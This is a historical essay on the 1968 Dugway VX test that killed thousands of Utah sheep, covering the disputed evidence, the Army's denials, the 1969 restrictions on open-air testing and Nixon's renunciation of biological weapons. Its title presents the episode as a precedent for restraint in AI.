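# The 1968 Dugway Sheep Kill as a Precedent for Restraint in Weapons and AI

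## The nerve agent test and the dead sheep of March 1968

In March 1968, thousands of sheep died in Utah after the US Army tested a nerve agent nearby. Within twenty months, Congress had restricted such tests and President Nixon had renounced biological weapons. Some people who work on AI risk cite the episode as a sign that a visible accident, well short of a catastrophe, could lead to restraint in AI too.

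Dugway Proving Ground, the site of the test, covers roughly 800,000 acres of desert southwest of Salt Lake City. The Army opened it in 1942, when US officials suspected Germany and Japan of developing chemical and biological weapons and wanted to be able to retaliate. Al Mauroni, then director of the US Air Force Center for Unconventional Weapons Studies, wrote in an essay for the Modern War Institute (2018) that Dugway's work in the 1950s and 1960s included testing artillery shells, bombs and aircraft spray tanks. By March 1968 its staff had run more than a hundred spray trials with nerve agents. Skull Valley lies east of the test ranges, across the Cedar Mountains. At the time, it had fewer than 50 residents and large flocks of sheep.

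Dugway tested both chemical and biological weapons. Chemical weapons use toxic, non-living substances, while biological weapons use living organisms or viruses, some of which can spread from person to person. In 1968 the United States could lawfully hold both. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but not their manufacture or storage, and the United States had not ratified it. Retellings sometimes wrongly call the weapons illegal. Mauroni objected strongly to this error in *Military.com Doesn't Understand Chem-Bio Warfare* (2026).

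VX, the agent in this case, blocks acetylcholinesterase, the enzyme that clears away a chemical messenger after a nerve has fired. The messenger builds up, muscles keep contracting, and the victim dies when breathing fails. About 10 milligrams on the skin can kill an adult. VX is an oily liquid that barely evaporates, although newspapers called it a nerve gas. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection*, a sceptical account of the episode, puts the volatility of VX at 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air, against 22,000 for the nerve agent sarin. Armies developed VX to contaminate ground and plants for days or longer. Any VX that reached Skull Valley therefore had to travel mainly as droplets, and would then have lain on the grass and snow that sheep eat.

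### From the test to the first concession

Dugway staff carried out three activities with nerve agents on 13 March 1968. According to a chronology in Utah Farm Bureau News' *We may have killed those ewes and rams*, published later that month, the first was an artillery demonstration at 3:30 pm using a short-lived agent. Soon afterwards, the staff burned 160 gallons of persistent agent in an open pit. At 5:30 pm, an F-4 jet flew about 150 feet above a target some 27 miles west of Skull Valley and sprayed VX from two tanks holding a total of 320 gallons. A little agent kept trickling from one tank as the pilot climbed, which an Army general later blamed on a valve that had opened too slowly. Mauroni denies that there was a leak, but even the Capital Research Center accepts that some VX came out during the climb.

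The next day herders near White Rock, on the western side of Skull Valley, saw sheep staggering, holding their heads to one side and sinking to the ground. Some died that day. The herders were Basque and spoke little English, so the news was slow to reach their employer. Within a few days thousands of sheep were dead or unable to stand, and no treatment helped.

On 18 March a federal agricultural investigator suggested to the rancher Alvin Hatch, who had most of the sick sheep, that an organophosphate might be responsible. This family of chemicals includes the nerve agents and many insecticides. Hatch asked Dugway, and officials assured him they were doing no testing that could harm his animals. A spokesman told reporters that the base was "definitely" not responsible. According to Axios' *Flashback* (2024), ranchers later said these denials had deprived them of the chance to treat their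 sheep.

The denial lasted until 21 March. Senator Frank Moss, a Utah Democrat, had asked the Pentagon what Dugway had been testing, and the Pentagon sent his office a summary of all three activities. His staff gave it to the press. Pentagon officials then said the document was for official use only and told his staff to withdraw it, but Moss's press assistant refused. That day, Army officials at Dugway were telling Hatch and several reporters that the tests could not possibly have harmed sheep. By the time Hatch and the reporters got back to Salt Lake City, radio and television were carrying Moss's release.

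The Army suspended testing on 22 March. Three days later Brigadier General William Stone of the Army Materiel Command told Utah's members of Congress that the Army was "highly suspect". On 18 April the Defense Department went further in a press release quoted in Woolf's *Army* (Salt Lake Tribune, 1998). The department said the evidence "points to the Army's involvement in the death of the sheep", though too many questions remained open to place blame conclusively. A few days later the Army told Moss that an unexpected shift in the wind could have carried small quantities of agent into the valleys, according to a wire story in Press' *Death Of Sheep* (1968).

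### The count and the compensation

Published totals range from under 4,000 sheep to 7,000, mostly because people counted different things at different times. Dugway's tally, which appears in Gizmodo's *Why Did 4,000 Sheep Die*, was 3,843 dead. TIME's *Toxicology*, from early April 1968, gives more than 4,500. But many sheep lay sick for weeks, and on 23 March ranchers began killing those that clearly would not recover. The compensation claim covered 4,372 dead sheep and 1,877 disabled ones that the owners had destroyed because they could not sell the meat or wool, a total of 6,249. Newspapers settled on about 6,400. Axios reports 6,400 dead and another 600 slaughtered.

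The larger figures may be compatible. Smithsonian magazine's *How the Death of 6,000 Sheep Spurred the American Debate* says that 90 percent of the affected animals were Hatch's. If the claim for 6,249 covered only his animals, the total loss would be about 6,900.

The Army paid $376,685 on that claim, or about $60 a sheep, which Mauroni puts at roughly twice the market value. Stanley Resor, the Secretary of the Army, authorised the first $5,000 in August 1968 and recommended that Congress approve the rest. The Army stated that its approval was not a finding of negligence. *Like sheep to the slaughter* (Deseret News, 1993) gives $1 million instead, without a breakdown. The smaller sum is better supported because it matches the recorded claim to the dollar.

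### What the investigators found

Investigators soon found low levels of cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block, in live and dead sheep and in some cattle. This pointed to an organophosphate, which could have been either VX or an insecticide.

The National Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, tried to do so. Its staff collected samples on 23 and 24 March and received VX from the Army for comparison on 4 April. By 12 April they had isolated a compound from snow, water, sheep's blood and liver, and grass from sheep's stomachs that behaved identically to the Army's agent, and they concluded that the matching responses could "only be attributed to the same chemical". The Capital Research Center finds this result strange because Stone had reported on 29 March that nobody had detected agent in soil, water or forage. A plausible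 explanation is that the Atlanta chemists had no reference sample until April. But the traces were extremely faint, and the Atlanta scientists also relied on circumstantial evidence, which they called "overwhelming": the Army had released a lethal product the day before the first losses, the flocks closest to the test fell ill first and worst, and all the affected sheep were apparently downwind.

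Stone's own investigation, which ran to over 1,000 pages, was more guarded. It recorded probable traces of "nerve agent or similar organic compound" in samples from the area. It also recorded a chemical related to Dugway's nerve agent in the blood, stomachs and livers of dead sheep, but experts questioned whether there was enough of it to kill them.

Researchers at Edgewood Arsenal, an Army chemical centre in Maryland, confirmed in 1970 that VX was present in snow and grass samples that had reached them about three weeks after the deaths. They called the evidence of nerve agent "incontrovertible". But they had trouble calculating how much VX the sheep had been exposed to, and wrote only that it was "possible" that the original amount was enough to kill them.

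Later accounts often misdescribe this report. It dates from 1970, the Army declassified it in 1978, and the public learned of it when Woolf wrote about it on 1 January 1998. Axios calls it a 1978 report. *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) applies the word "incontrovertible" to the claim that nerve agent caused the deaths and leaves out the word "possible".

In 1972, Edgewood researchers tested the cause more directly with a feeding experiment. Sheep that ate grass contaminated with VX developed, in Woolf's summary, exactly the symptoms seen in Skull Valley, while those that ate grass contaminated with several common insecticides developed different ones. This is consistent with an earlier field trial, in which investigators moved healthy sheep into the suspect area within weeks of the deaths and these sheep also sickened. When investigators repeated the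 trial with sheep and cattle after five months, the animals stayed well, as one would expect if a poison on the plants had broken down by then.

### Mauroni's dissent

Mauroni is the best-informed critic of this conclusion. He obtained Stone's report under the Freedom of Information Act for a book he published in 2000, and he argues that the verdict against the Army was political. He says state officials had decided early, while the Army's leaders wanted to pay the ranchers, admit as little as possible and get back to testing. This is a fair reason to discount the Army's 1968 concessions as evidence. It has less force against the Edgewood work of 1970 and 1972, which came after the payment and was filed by the Army without publicity. His case also rests on five points about the physical evidence.

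He notes first that Dugway's scientists accounted for 98 percent of the VX. By his figures that left about five gallons, or some 40 pounds, and he doubts that so little could have killed thousands of sheep. According to Army documents that the Deseret News obtained, up to 20 pounds may have left the proving ground as fine droplets. At 10 milligrams on the skin for a lethal human dose, 20 pounds is some 900,000 doses. The biologist Matthew Meselson, in an article that a member of Congress put into the record (Meselson (1969), in *Chemical and Biological Weapons*), gave the affected area as about 200 square miles. Twenty pounds spread evenly over that area comes to about 17 micrograms per square metre. The National Research Council describes an experiment in which sheep ate VX daily for 55 days, and 3 micrograms a day was enough to lower their cholinesterase. A sheep grazing several square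 metres could have taken in far more than that. The missing 2 percent was therefore not a trivial amount, but this calculation is rough and a dose that lowers cholinesterase is not necessarily lethal, so the doubt about quantity that the Edgewood researchers expressed in 1970 remains.

His second point is the distance between the target and the sheep, and the mountain range in between. The nearest sick sheep were 27 miles from the target and the farthest about 45. Large drops of VX could not have travelled that far, but small ones could. A droplet 50 microns across takes more than an hour and a half to fall 1,500 feet, the height to which the pilot climbed, and a 20-mile-an-hour wind would carry it about 30 miles in that time. The Cedar Mountains rise only 1,000 to 1,200 feet between the test area and the nearest flocks. The Interagency Ad Hoc Advisory Committee, which reviewed Dugway's safety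 after the deaths, evidently took this route seriously, since it recommended that large VX tests release nothing above 300 feet and produce no significant share of droplets under 100 microns.

Accounts of the wind direction differ. The Army told Moss that the wind blew generally from the southwest. According to Woolf, Dugway's weather reports show it blowing from the northwest during the test and from the west later, as a small storm front passed. Dugway scientists said at the time that it was blowing away from the sheep during the test, although squalls crossed from Dugway to the flocks the next day. The Defense Department suggested that a rain shower had washed the agent out of the air. That is plausible, but nobody has established the agent's actual path.

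Mauroni also writes that no people or other animals were harmed, but some other animals do seem to have been. Utah Farm Bureau News (1968) carried a 27 March announcement that birds, rabbits and other animals had apparently been affected, and Woolf mentions a few dead birds and rabbits. The sheep were more exposed than the animals around them because they grazed and got their water from snow, while the herders' horses ate alfalfa that people had brought in.

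The evidence on whether the nerve agent harmed people is inconclusive. Army doctors reported no sign of nerve agent illness among residents. But normal cholinesterase levels vary so widely that a small drop cannot be recognised without a blood test from before the accident. Ray Peck, who lived between two of the affected flocks and ate a handful of snow on 14 March, had a reading of 6.6, which was below the normal range of 7.5 to 16.2 in one Army document but within the range in others. His family fell ill that week. Sanford Leffingwell, a physician at the Centers for Disease Control, told the Deseret News in 1993 that an ordinary infection was still the more likely explanation.

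Mauroni suggests pesticides as an alternative explanation. Organophosphate insecticides were in common use, and an Army intelligence officer learned that ranchers had hired planes to spray fields a few miles north of the White Rock sheep. The ranchers said they had sprayed heptachlor on 15 March, a day after the first sheep fell ill. Unlike organophosphates, heptachlor does not act by blocking cholinesterase. Mauroni suspects that the ranchers were hiding something, because witnesses were unsure of the date and the planes' tanks had been cleaned. But flocks on the sprayed range suffered no serious losses, and the VX found in the snow and grass and the feeding experiment of 1972 also count against the theory.

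His last point is that the symptoms differed from those seen in tests. When Dugway's scientists gave VX to sheep in 1968, the animals had laboured breathing, convulsions and heavy salivation, and either died quickly or recovered completely. Many Skull Valley sheep breathed normally, had dry mouths, lingered for weeks and did not respond to atropine, the standard treatment. This was puzzling in 1968, when, as Mauroni says himself, nobody had data on how low doses of VX affect sheep. The 1972 experiment largely explains the difference, because it reproduced the Skull Valley symptoms with contaminated grass. Sheep that kept eating such grass would have taken in small doses daily, which may also be why they lingered. It is less clear why atropine failed. The drug counters some effects of nerve agents but does not restore muscle strength, so a weakened sheep might still have been unable to stand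 after treatment.

The combined evidence makes VX from the test by far the most likely cause. It is still uncertain how much VX reached the valley and by what path.

### What the Army has admitted

In May 1969, three Army officials admitted under oath and hostile questioning that the Army's nerve agent had killed the sheep. The hearings are recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Environmental Dangers of Open-Air Testing of Lethal Chemicals* (1969), and the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1969) reprinted the New York Times report. Stone testified that the Army had "definitely" identified the poison by mid-May 1968, and the officials conceded that Dugway's spokesman had not told reporters the truth. This testimony came a year before the Edgewood report, which a campaigner whom Woolf interviewed in 1998 called the "first documented admission", a phrase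 others have repeated.

The Army as an institution has never accepted responsibility. Colonel John Como, Dugway's commander, said in a statement for Woolf's story that the Army "did not, and still doesn't". He conceded only that the test "may have" contributed to the deaths, which is hard to reconcile with what Stone had told Congress. Accounts published as late as 2026 report no change.

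## How the accident led to limits on open-air testing

The Army paused its nerve agent tests in March 1968, but the accident did not end them. A committee under the Surgeon General of the Public Health Service reviewed safety at Dugway that year and produced rules for continuing large VX tests. Few people in Utah pressed for further action. According to Smithsonian magazine, the military was the state's largest employer, and officials feared that too much investigation might lead the Army to move the base.

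Live releases continued for more than a year. According to Army documents that the Deseret News obtained, Dugway ran a weapons course for officers and CIA staff until June 1969. At each session the Army fired 12 sarin shells, and the audience watched the effect on laboratory animals by closed-circuit television.

The Army also kept testing at Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland, 21 miles from Baltimore. *An Analysis of Chemical Agent Tests at Carroll Island, Maryland* (Ward and Pinkham, 1973) gives yearly figures that add up to about 97 pounds of nerve agents and similar compounds on three outdoor sites in 1967, 72 pounds in 1968 and 68 pounds in 1969. Some of this may have been old stock that staff neutralised on the ground.

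The last open-air nerve agent trials probably took place at Edgewood in the first half of July 1969, sixteen months after the sheep died. *A Summary of Ecological Investigations at Edgewood Arsenal, Maryland* (Ward, 1971) dates the end of lethal testing there to 14 July. Dugway's trials ended the same year.

The Army documents list 1,635 field trials or demonstrations with nerve agents at Dugway between 1951 and 1969, which used at least 494,700 pounds of agent. Of that, 362,100 pounds went into 52 trials of disposal methods, though the Deseret News describes the full amount as released into Utah's winds. In some earlier weapons tests, the Army had recovered far less agent than it did in the March 1968 test. In September 1962 it released 2,800 pounds of VX from the air, and only 4 percent reached the ground within the test grid. It is unclear whether any left the base, and the public learned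 of the test only decades later.

### What the events of 1969 added

On 4 February 1969 NBC's programme *First Tuesday* broadcast a film on chemical and biological weapons that covered the dead sheep and the Army's practice of sinking old munitions at sea. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman from New York, watched it with his wife. By his account, she asked what he knew about the subject and he answered "Nothing". Other members of Congress knew little more. Muskie (1969), a Democratic senator from Maine, told the Senate that until a year earlier gas and germ warfare had "seemed a subject for science fiction".

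The film brought the Utah story to a national audience and gained it a political sponsor in McCarthy, who represented Buffalo and so had no local jobs at Dugway to protect. He questioned the Pentagon about its programme and pushed for hearings, which began that spring. On 20 and 21 May, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Government Operations examined the Dugway tests. Its chairman, Henry Reuss, told the Army's witnesses as he swore them in that their credibility was on trial, according to a press report reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (1969). The witnesses conceded that Dugway's spokesman had misled reporters, which gave Congress a reason to doubt the Army's other assurances about safety.

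The enquiries also drew attention to Operation CHASE, short for "Cut Holes And Sink 'Em", in which the military loaded old chemical weapons onto ships and sank the ships. The Army was planning to send 27,000 tons of gas containers by rail from Colorado to the east coast to be sunk at sea. Muskie complained that the trains would pass through large cities without major precautions. This widened the issue, because the sheep had died in a valley with fewer than 50 residents, while the trains would have brought the danger to many voters and their representatives. The Army postponed the plan on 12 May. In June a National Academy of Sciences panel advised it to destroy the weapons where they were stored if possible, and the Defense Department agreed.

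By early July the Senate Armed Services Committee, which usually defended the military, had cut the chemical and biological weapons programme. The Press' *Chemical Warfare U.S. Bid To Cut Programme* (1969) called this the first concrete step by Congress to curb the programme and gave much of the credit to Thomas McIntyre, a New Hampshire Democrat who chaired a subcommittee on military research.

The halt at Edgewood followed within days and is the clearest evidence that political pressure could stop the tests without a new accident. Ward writes that Edgewood had no accidents, no serious illnesses related to the tests and no complaints from neighbours. The Army suspended lethal testing there because members of Congress and other officials objected to the programme's existence. It then asked outside scientists, led by Ivan Bennett of New York University, to review the site. In September they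 praised its "enviable record for safety" and recommended that testing resume with extra precautions. The Secretary of the Army approved their report in December, after Congress had passed the new law. Lethal testing had not resumed when Ward and Pinkham published their analysis in 1973.

News of a nerve agent leak at a US base on Okinawa broke on 18 July, four days after the Edgewood halt. The leak had injured 24 people, none fatally. Unlike the Utah accident, it had undisputed human victims. The news also revealed that the United States was storing chemical weapons on the island, which led to protests there and in Japan. Within a week, US officials said they would remove the weapons. The news came too late to explain the committee's cut or the halt at Edgewood, but it was still recent when the full Senate debated the issue in August.

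### The McIntyre amendment and the law of November 1969

McIntyre proposed an amendment to the annual military procurement bill to put controls on chemical and biological agents. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird supported it, and the Senate adopted it by 91 votes to 0 on 11 August, as Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 62* records. Muskie said in the debate that the Dugway accident and the dumping plan "may have been blessings in disguise", because they had alerted the country to a danger. His remark is an early version of the argument that a limited accident can be a useful warning.

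Four days later Meselson (1969) wrote to a Senate aide to welcome the amendment as a sign that the Senate would keep these programmes under review. He also asked whether the phrase "lethal chemical or biological agents" covered biological agents meant only to incapacitate. The final text covers them, since it refers to "any lethal chemical or any biological warfare agent".

The amendment became section 409 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), which took effect on 19 November. The section works by withholding money. The military may not spend any funds on an open-air test of these agents within the United States until it has met four conditions:

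1. The Secretary of Defense has determined that the test is necessary in the interests of national security.
2. The Secretary has given the details to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, who may direct the Surgeon General and other qualified people to review the hazards and recommend precautions.
3. The Secretary of Defense has put any recommended precautions into effect.
4. The Secretary has notified the presiding officers of both houses of Congress at least 30 days before the test.

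These conditions are weaker than they appear in many summaries. The health secretary may order a review but does not have to. Congress is notified of tests but cannot veto them. If the Surgeon General's advice would prevent a test, the President can override it on national security grounds, provided he explains the decision to Congress. He can also suspend the whole section during a declared war or national emergency.

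The law is a conditional restriction that Congress wrote and Nixon signed, though later accounts often describe it as a ban he imposed. The confusion probably arises because he renounced biological weapons six days after signing it.

Other parts of section 409 correspond closely to the other scandals of 1969. The Secretary must give Congress ten days' notice before moving agents to or from a military base and warn the governors of the states on the route. The United States must inform the host country before storing agents abroad. But the law did little about dumping. In August 1970 senators questioned an Army decision to sink more than 12,500 nerve agent rockets in the Atlantic, as the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Dumping of Nerve Gas Rockets in the Ocean* (1970) records. That October Congress extended the controls to disposal and required the military to make agents harmless first, except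 in emergencies, according to the U.S. Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994).

### The cost to defensive research

Mauroni, who doubts that VX killed the sheep, argues that the law has left US forces less prepared for a chemical attack. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, he accepts that the military can test protective suits and detectors in laboratories, and he expects the equipment to work as well outdoors. He is more worried about predicting how agents spread and how long they last. The military's dispersion model, the Hazard Prediction and Assessment Capability, estimates where an agent will land and how many people it will harm, but nobody can check those estimates against new outdoor releases in the United States.

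He gives two practical examples. Military planners disagree about whether VX on an air base's concrete and asphalt would stay dangerous briefly or for days to weeks. When the United States considered bombing Syria's chemical weapons sites, it could not confidently predict how much agent the strikes would release.

One cancelled series of trials supports his complaint. According to the Department of Defense's *DTC Test 69-12* (2002), the military planned 54 trials to measure how fast VX and three other nerve agents evaporate from different kinds of ground, in different weather and with different drop sizes. It completed three at Edgewood in the spring of 1969 before new restrictions on open-air testing ended the series. The other 51 might have helped settle the disagreement about VX.

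The law does not forbid outdoor tests with live agent. Mauroni proposes putting a few grams of agent on asphalt, soil and concrete, or some VX on the wing of an obsolete aircraft in the desert. The Secretary of Defense could seek to do this under section 409, and Mauroni himself says that officials need only the fortitude to make the case, so the main obstacle is political. Researchers can also study evaporation from concrete in a sealed chamber and use harmless substitutes outdoors to study drift, although neither method fully reproduces a real attack. The limits do hurt defensive research, but it is hard to judge how much when the military has not shown that a particular outdoor test is worth the political trouble.

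### The sheep deaths of 1953

Utah had already had a similar accident that led to no such law. In the spring of 1953, about 4,400 sheep, most of them newborn lambs, died in flocks that had wintered near the Nevada nuclear test site and then returned to the Cedar City area. Ranchers saw burns on the animals, and many lambs were stillborn or stunted. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear tests, announced in January 1954 that radiation was not to blame. Government experts pointed to malnutrition and poor grazing instead.

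The ranchers sued and lost in 1956, when a federal judge, A. Sherman Christensen, accepted the government's account. In 1982, after congressional investigators had uncovered more of the record, he ruled that government officials had deceived his court by withholding evidence and pressuring witnesses. He ordered a new trial, but an appeals court overturned his ruling and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1986, so the ranchers never won a lasting judgment that fallout had killed their sheep. The scientific case for their claim had grown stronger in the meantime. In 1979 Harold Knapp, a former commission scientist, calculated that the ewes could have received fatal doses from fallout on the plants they ate.

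Open-air nuclear testing in Nevada resumed in 1955 and continued, with a break from late 1958, until 1962. A treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain ended such tests in 1963, after years of public concern about fallout around the world.

One important difference between the two cases was who controlled the evidence. In 1953 the commission ran the tests, held the radiation data and issued the official finding on the cause, and its denial survived for decades. In 1968 the Army's denial lasted only days because Senator Moss published the test summary, and a civilian laboratory then matched the poison to the Army's sample.

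The weapons also differed in importance. In the spring of 1953 the United States was fighting in Korea and competing with the Soviet Union to develop the hydrogen bomb, so officials regarded nuclear testing as essential. In 1969 the Secretary of Defense was willing to accept limits on open-air tests of chemical weapons, and no senator voted against them. The Vietnam War had also made the public trust the military less. Muskie traced the first major complaints about chemical warfare to the use of tear gas, defoliants and napalm in Vietnam, not to the accident in Utah.

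A single comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because they all favored the same outcome. The timing of events in 1968 and 1969 is more informative. The Army had largely conceded its involvement by the end of April 1968, yet live testing continued for another year. Testing stopped only after television, McCarthy and the hearings had made it a national issue, and the halt extended to Edgewood, where nothing had gone wrong. Clear evidence of what killed the sheep may have been necessary to stop the testing, but it was not enough on its own.

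The sheep deaths mattered because they gave NBC and McCarthy a concrete example of harm, but Congress may not have needed that example to act. The plan to send gas by rail through large cities might have led to some restrictions by itself, though perhaps more on transport and dumping than on testing.

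## What the accident contributed to Nixon's decision on biological weapons

The accident in Utah involved a chemical weapon, yet on 25 November 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons and kept chemical ones. Anyone who attributes his decision to the accident has to explain this mismatch. The government has declassified many papers from the review that led to the decision, so readers can check what his advisers wrote and said about accidents.

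### The White House review

Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for the review. On 30 April 1969 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and the government's "public posture". Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared these concerns. On 23 May he advised Nixon to order a study, citing uncertainty about US policy and "increasing public concern". The House hearings on Dugway, which had ended two days earlier, may have strengthened Kissinger's case, but they did not start the process, because Laird had written almost three weeks before they opened.

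In *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, Kissinger (1969) then gave the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies a list of topics to examine. Most concerned the foreign threat, the military uses of the weapons, research and arms control. He also asked about testing, stockpiling and the "environmental control and public affairs aspects" of US policy.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, wanted to expand the chemical programme and keep the biological one, so that the United States could answer a Soviet chemical or biological attack in kind without using nuclear weapons. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of mostly academic scientists, argued that biological weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act, and so of little use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's systems analysts largely agreed with the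 scientists, and Laird withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper.

On 10 July, Britain presented a draft treaty to the disarmament conference in Geneva that would have banned the production, possession and use of biological weapons but not chemical ones. Many delegations disliked separating the two, and in September the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a ban on both. But the British draft suited Laird, who told his staff that summer to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two different programmes together. The United States could support the draft without giving up its nerve agents.

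Kissinger discussed the options with the agencies for 90 minutes on 30 October. The minutes, published as the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that only the Joint Chiefs wanted a full biological capability. Their representative, Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, said that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians. He also suggested using a non-lethal agent to help capture an island, since it would cause a high fever that began within two to four days and lasted a week or more. Vincent McRae of the White House science office answered that there was little data on how well this would work. When Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons if it was already using nuclear ones in a war, Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction one wanted. Kissinger also asked whether anyone could be sure that an epidemic in Western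 Europe would not spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy replied that the population could be prepared for that.

Nixon met the full National Security Council on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping biological weapons but did not press the point. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, said that the public was very interested in the subject and that the value of being able to retaliate with germs was unclear. Laird wanted to treat biological and chemical weapons separately because he feared that opponents of biological warfare would turn against chemical warfare too. Nixon sided with the majority and remarked that "the public relations aspect is very important". He announced his decision a week later.

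### What Nixon gave up and what he kept

In the order, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the United States renounced all use of biological weapons, even in retaliation and even with agents meant only to incapacitate. It limited its programme to defensive research, although scientists could still study offensive techniques where they needed to know what to defend against. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks, and the government endorsed the aims of the British draft.

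Nixon kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and retaliate against them. He repeated an existing promise not to use lethal chemicals first and extended it to incapacitating ones. However, he exempted tear gas and herbicides, which US forces were using in Vietnam. He also promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate.

This left toxins such as botulinum toxin, poisons that living organisms make. They do not reproduce or spread from person to person, so they act like chemical weapons, but the military produced them by growing bacteria. *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) points to a transcript in which a Navy captain has to explain to Kissinger what a toxin is and how it differs from a nerve agent. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins as well, including any that chemists might synthesise.

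The papers explain fairly clearly why Nixon treated biological and chemical weapons differently. In a summary for the October meeting, National Security Council staff wrote that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, and a biological counterattack would come too late, because the government would first have to detect the outbreak and the enemy's population would then take days to fall ill. Nerve agents worked within minutes, and the Soviet Union was thought to have more of them than the United States. Retaliating with nerve agents would also force Soviet troops to wear the same cumbersome masks and suits that American troops would need.

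Nixon also gave up little military capability by ending the biological weapons programme, which most of his advisers did not value. Vannoy admitted that the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agents. The arsenal had only eight aircraft sprayers for biological agents and no missiles to deliver them. The programme cost about $36 million a year, compared with $172 million for the chemical programme, although the larger figure included tear gas and herbicides.

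### Accidents in the declassified papers

The best evidence on the role of accidents is *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a 51-page report that an interagency committee, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, wrote for the meeting of 18 November. The committee began by listing four causes of the recent controversy. The first was "a series of incidents relating to testing, transportation, disposal and overseas storage", and the others were the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, new arms control proposals, and action in Congress. Later it wrote that accidents "since early 1968" had sharpened criticism at home and abroad. The committee did not name Dugway, Skull Valley or the sheep, but it almost certainly had them in mind, given the date and the reference to testing.

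The committee did not mention the danger of an accidental release from a test or a laboratory in its arguments against biological weapons. It gave three reasons against keeping a lethal capability: nobody could be certain of controlling the area affected, the country did not seem to need such weapons to deter a biological attack, and keeping them would limit the country's options in arms control. Its reasons against incapacitating agents were that their value for deterrence or retaliation was doubtful, that most countries would consider their first use illegal, and that an enemy might not distinguish them from lethal ones.

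The committee did apply the lesson of the accidents to chemical weapons, where officials who wanted to keep the capability saw an accident with VX as a reason to develop safer nerve agent weapons. The Pentagon was developing "binary" shells and bombs, which hold two relatively harmless chemicals in separate compartments and mix them into a nerve agent only after firing. The committee noted that the two chemicals could be transported separately, so that a crash or leak would release nothing lethal, and that this might ease political as well as technical problems. It expected the first binary weapons in 1974 at the earliest.

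The October minutes and the staff summary do not mention an accident, though Kissinger referred in passing to the removal of chemical weapons from Okinawa, which followed the leak there. Nixon ordered the Pentagon to keep improving safety in both programmes, which the agencies already agreed on. The Office of the Historian briefly describes nearly 30 documents from the review and its aftermath in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, and none of the descriptions mentions Skull Valley or an accident. This is weak evidence, because most of the descriptions are only a sentence or two long.

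The record therefore supports only the limited claim that accidents helped make the subject controversial and that the controversy helped bring about the review. During the review, officials judged biological weapons mainly on their military value and the political damage of keeping them. The accidents could still have mattered by adding to that damage. The council's staff wrote that the political damage from keeping a full biological capability would be "unacceptable", and some of the hostility they expected must have come from the events of the previous twenty months. But the staff did not explain how they reached this judgement, and the use of chemicals in Vietnam had also created much of the hostility.

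### The historians' explanations

Historians give different weight to these influences. In *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, emphasised public pressure and the television coverage of early 1969, although he also discussed scientists and diplomacy. This explanation gives the sheep the largest role, because the NBC film used them as an example. It fits Kissinger's stated reason for ordering the study and Nixon's interest in public relations, but it does not explain why Nixon kept chemical weapons, which had caused the public outcry.

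The scientists' advice explains Nixon's decision better than the accident does. The fullest early account of that advice is Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1974). Meselson had studied the subject for the government's arms control agency in the summer of 1963, with access to secret files and a tour of the Army's biological research centre at Fort Detrick. He concluded that biological weapons were cheap, best suited to killing large populations, and most effective in a surprise attack. He argued that a country with nuclear weapons should therefore not develop them, because the work could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of small states and terrorists. Masks and filtered air would protect people against many agents, and a country could develop these defences without building germ weapons.

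His report had little effect. He was at first reluctant to campaign in public because he feared that attention to the American programme would interest other countries in copying it. By 1966 he had changed his mind, and he and his Harvard colleague John Edsall organised a petition for a high-level review. About 5,000 scientists had signed it when they delivered it to the White House in February 1967. President Johnson seems to have ignored it, and a later Pentagon review had no result.

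He had better luck in 1969. Kissinger had been his neighbour in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave him a route to the president. He testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in closed session on the day Laird wrote his memo. He also circulated papers and helped to organise a conference on the subject that summer. Primack and von Hippel write that he did not take part directly in the review, while Tucker places him on the science committee's panel. Either way, officials at the October meeting discussed many of the same issues. Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could.

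Primack and von Hippel had every reason to stress the influence of scientists, since their book was about whether outside advisers could be effective. Yet they write that the Army's "massive blunder" at Dugway drew more attention to the dangers than the scientists could have hoped to draw by themselves. The 1967 petition supports them to some extent, because it failed to secure the kind of review that Nixon ordered in 1969, after the accident. But the president had also changed. The chemical and biological programmes had grown under Kennedy and Johnson, so Nixon could cut them without repudiating his own party's record.

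In *Morality and American Foreign Policy* (1992), the Catholic priest Robert McElroy stressed moral revulsion as a reason for Nixon's decision. Revulsion may well have shaped public opinion, but there is little sign of it in the October discussion. Kissinger asked whether the United States would refrain on moral grounds from using biological weapons first, even if it could conceal the attack. Ronald Spiers of the State Department replied that he could imagine circumstances in which it would use them, though he thought it would then be using nuclear weapons too.

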